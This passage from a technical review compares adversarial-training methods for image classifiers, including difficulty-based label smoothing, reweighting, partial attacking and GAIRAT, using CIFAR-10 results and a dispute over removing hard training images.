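| Network's own cross-entropy loss | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Network's own EL2N | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| Network's own error count | 54.0% | 55.2% |

The borrowed scores gave about half the improvement that the best score did, and slightly more than the network's own loss did. But C-scores measure something different from error counts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of borrowing. All the network's own scores also came from clean images, which suggests that difficulty on clean images is often an adequate guide to which labels to soften.

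Another experiment changed the training method but apparently kept the architecture. Softening labels raised MART's robust accuracy from 52.2% to 52.8% with MART's own ranking, and to 53.2% with a ranking from TRADES. Lee and colleagues suggest that MART distorts its own ranking because it gives hard images more weight during training.

Rankings also carry over between runs of the same method. When Lee and colleagues restarted training from scratch with error counts from an earlier run, robust accuracy was 53.7% for PGD-AT, compared with 54.0% when they continued the original run. For TRADES, the two values were 55.1% and 55.2%.

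None of these experiments trains the same large network once with its own ranking and once with a small network's ranking, keeping everything else fixed. That comparison would directly measure how much worse the large network performs with the small network's ranking than with its own. A third run that applied the same treatment to randomly chosen images would show how much either ranking contributes.

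### Softer targets

Some treatments need no ranking. Dong, Xu and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which discourages a network from becoming much more confident about an attacked image than it has been about the clean one. For each image i, the method keeps a running average p of the network's predictions on the clean image and updates it every epoch:

pᵢ ← 0.9 pᵢ + 0.1 f(xᵢ)

It then adds a penalty to the usual loss on the attacked image x′:

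30 × ‖f(x′ᵢ) − p̂ᵢ‖²

Here p̂ is the average rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. The weight increases gradually to 30 early in training.

For an ambiguous image of a ship with a running average of 70% ship and 30% plane, raising the probability of "ship" to 0.99 would cut the cross-entropy loss by about 0.35 but add a penalty of about 5. The total loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.71, so training does little to push the network towards memorising the label. For an easy image with an average close to 100% ship, the penalty has little effect.

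Dong, Xu and colleagues compared this method with several others, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final checkpoint | Clean accuracy, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.7% | 41.8% | 84.8% |
| Same label smoothing for every image | 49.0% | 44.4% | 85.2% |
| Co-teaching | 49.6% | 48.5% | 82.2% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2% | 49.7% | 81.9% |
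| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.4% | 49.8% | 85.3% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 82.8% |

Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the labels with the network's own past predictions. Distillation trains the network to match the outputs of other trained networks, and here it also averages the network's weights over time. The last three methods have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack, but distillation's clean accuracy is about 2.5 points higher than temporal ensembling's. Dong, Xu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set, so those values may be slightly too high.

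The method of Lee and colleagues, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, does use a ranking. It scales the error counts to a score s from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, then sets the target probability of the labelled class to:

1 − (1 − λ)s

The remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. With λ = 0.5, the value for CIFAR-10, the hardest image gets a target of 0.5 for its labelled class, and an image with a score of 0.2 gets 0.9.

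Lee and colleagues compared this with removing the hardest tenth and with smoothing every label by about the same average amount. These are the results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Treatment | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, under A3 | TRADES, clean | TRADES, under A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Remove hardest tenth | 86.4% | 52.6% | 84.1% | 54.6% |
| Smooth all labels equally | 87.0% | 52.0% | 86.3% | 54.0% |
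| Smooth in proportion to difficulty | 87.1% | 54.0% | 85.4% | 55.2% |

Equal smoothing hardly changed robust accuracy, so the benefit depends on which images get the softer labels. With PGD-AT, proportional smoothing also raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (a smaller set of larger photographs). On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy more on the five hardest classes, from 36.0% to 39.4%, than on the five easiest, from 67.6% to 68.7%.

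This result doesn't prove that the original labels were unsuitable, since any softer target also limits the network's confidence. The softened target for an ambiguous image of a ship gives "frog" as much probability as "plane", so it doesn't accurately describe the image.

### Lower weights and adaptive targets

Another option is to give hard images less weight. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability the network assigned to the correct class when the image was attacked. An image with a probability of 0.8 counted eight times as much as one with 0.1. They also tried adaptive targets, which combined 10% of the original label with 90% of a running average of the network's predictions on the attacked image.

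Reweighting and adaptive targets were both tested in fast adversarial training, where each epoch starts from the previous epoch's perturbations to save time. After 38 epochs, a WRN-34-10 reached 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with reweighting and 51.2% with adaptive targets. The published result for the same fast method without either was 44.5%. The best competing fast method had reached 51.1% but needed about four times as much training.

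Reweighting also helped when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a trained WRN-34-10 for five epochs with 500,000 extra images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.5% with plain adversarial training and 56.4% with reweighting. Adding a penalty for differences between the clean and attacked outputs raised it to 57.0%.

In ordinary PGD training, however, the reweighting failed. Lee and colleagues reran Liu and colleagues' code and got only 25.9% clean accuracy and 21.9% under A3. Adaptive targets raised accuracy under A3 from 51.8% to 52.9%. The reweighting failure may come from feedback, since a network that does badly on a class early on will give that class less weight and may never learn it. When Lee and colleagues instead set the weights from 90 epochs of error counts, PGD-AT reached 53.2%. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' weights worked in fast training.

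### Attacking only some of the images

Difficulty can also determine which examples get more computation. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) divided the training set into images that they attacked and images that the network saw only in clean form. Attacking half the images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

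In their standard setup, PGD takes seven steps, so an attacked image needs about eight passes forward and back through the network, seven for the attack and one for the weight update. A clean image needs only the last of these. Attacking only half the images would cut the average from 8 passes per image to 4.5, or by about 44%. The ranking came from a separate classifier trained without attacks. If that classifier were the same size and trained for as long, it would add one pass per image and shrink the saving to 31%, unless several later runs shared the ranking.

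Losch and colleagues ranked images by the entropy of the classifier's predictions, averaged over its training. Entropy is high when several classes get similar probabilities. Attacking high-entropy images tended to give more robustness than attacking low-entropy ones, though the advantage shrank on more complex datasets.

The same pattern appeared with whole classes. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10 during training, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 37.8% of attacked test images from the other nine classes. When they attacked only the cars, it correctly classified 17.1%. Training on attacked cats even protected trucks better than training on attacked cars did, with 53% correct compared with 35%. These experiments limited the perturbation's total size (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each pixel value, so the percentages are not comparable with those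 for a budget of 8/255.

*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* recommends the opposite emphasis. After the first drop in learning rate, its experiments with TRADES changed the weight on the robustness penalty for only part of the training set. Lowering the weight on the hardest 30% of images raised clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the easiest 30%. Raising the weight on the easiest 30% was a better way to improve robustness than raising it on the hardest 30%.

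Timing may explain why the two sets of results differ. Losch and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, which usually comes before the network has memorised many hard images. The TRADES experiments changed the weights just as that memorisation normally begins. Attacks on hard images could therefore be useful early in training and harmful later.

### More weight on vulnerable images

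GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) puts more weight on images that PGD can break in few steps, which are usually close to the decision boundary. Dong, Liu and Shang compared it with plain PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The table shows the robust accuracy of each network:

| Attack | PGD-AT | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 51.0% | 59.3% |
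| AutoAttack | 48.1% | 32.3% |
| Square Attack | 56.2% | 42.0% |
| RayS | 56.9% | 44.2% |
| Perturbations made on another network | 62.2% | 58.1% |

GAIRAT is more than seven points better than plain training under ten-step PGD, but almost 16 points worse under AutoAttack. The extra PGD steps in the second row barely change the result, so stopping PGD too soon does not explain the disagreement between the two attacks.

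The results for Square Attack and RayS point to the cause. Neither attack uses gradients, and RayS uses only the predicted class. They are weaker than PGD against the plain network, as expected of attacks with less information, but much stronger than PGD against GAIRAT. Successful perturbations therefore exist within the budget, but PGD does not find them by following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

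Dong, Liu and Shang suspect that the hard images cause this. Images from different classes that lie close to the decision boundary can have overlapping sets of allowed perturbations. Forcing the network to separate them may distort the loss surface, so that small uphill steps lead to a local maximum that isn't the highest. They did not test this mechanism directly.

MART, which also emphasises hard images, had the same problem to a lesser degree. It beat TRADES by 1.3 points under ten-step PGD but was 2.0 points worse under AutoAttack.

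### The dispute over removal

The results of the studies that removed hard images from CIFAR-10 conflict on whether those images help before overfitting begins, and results on other datasets conflict too. With PGD training, Dong, Liu and Shang also removed 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and lost less than one point of robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that hard images still helped on SVHN when training stopped early, and advised against simply removing them.

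Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to class balance. Liu and colleagues chose equal numbers of images from each class, whereas the hardest images overall come mostly from a few classes. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues removed a tenth of CIFAR-10 each way and trained with TRADES. Robust accuracy under A3 rose from 54.1% to 54.6% when they ignored class, and to 54.2% when they removed equal numbers from each class.

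The choice of test attack probably matters more. Dong, Liu and Shang saw the benefit of hard images disappear when they switched from PGD to AutoAttack. Three comparisons from two other studies show a similar reversal, even when the removal is balanced by class:

| Treatment | Change under PGD | Change under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching, ResNet-18 (Dong, Xu and colleagues) | −1.4 points | +1.9 points (AutoAttack) |
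| Hardest tenth removed, PGD-AT (Lee and colleagues) | −0.3 points | +0.8 points (A3) |
| Hardest tenth of each class removed, TRADES (Lee and colleagues) | −0.6 points | +0.1 points (A3) |

Testing Liu and colleagues' networks with AutoAttack instead of PGD might therefore remove much of the disagreement.

The amount of data removed also matters. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy rose until they had removed about 20% of CIFAR-10, then began to fall. Liu and colleagues changed the training set in steps of 20%, so they could have missed a peak at a smaller amount.

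Lee and colleagues also proved, in a simplified two-class model, that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy. The proof adds little to the experiments because it assumes that hard examples contain no robust features. The decline also depends on the classifier having a constant bias towards one class. With no bias, the formula gives the same robust accuracy for any number of hard examples.

There is less disagreement that removing hard images lowers clean accuracy. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 training images, a WRN-28-10 correctly classified about 156 more of the 10,000 test images under the A3 attack, but about 249 fewer without an attack. Dong, Liu and Shang also accept that clean accuracy falls, and they present removal as a way to study hard images rather than as a training method.

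In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 45.7% instead of 46.1%, and clean accuracy was 82.3% instead of 86.8%. Removing the same images raised robust accuracy to 48.8% and left clean accuracy at 86.0%. The correct labels of these images therefore contributed almost nothing to the final network's robustness, although they did help it classify ordinary photographs.
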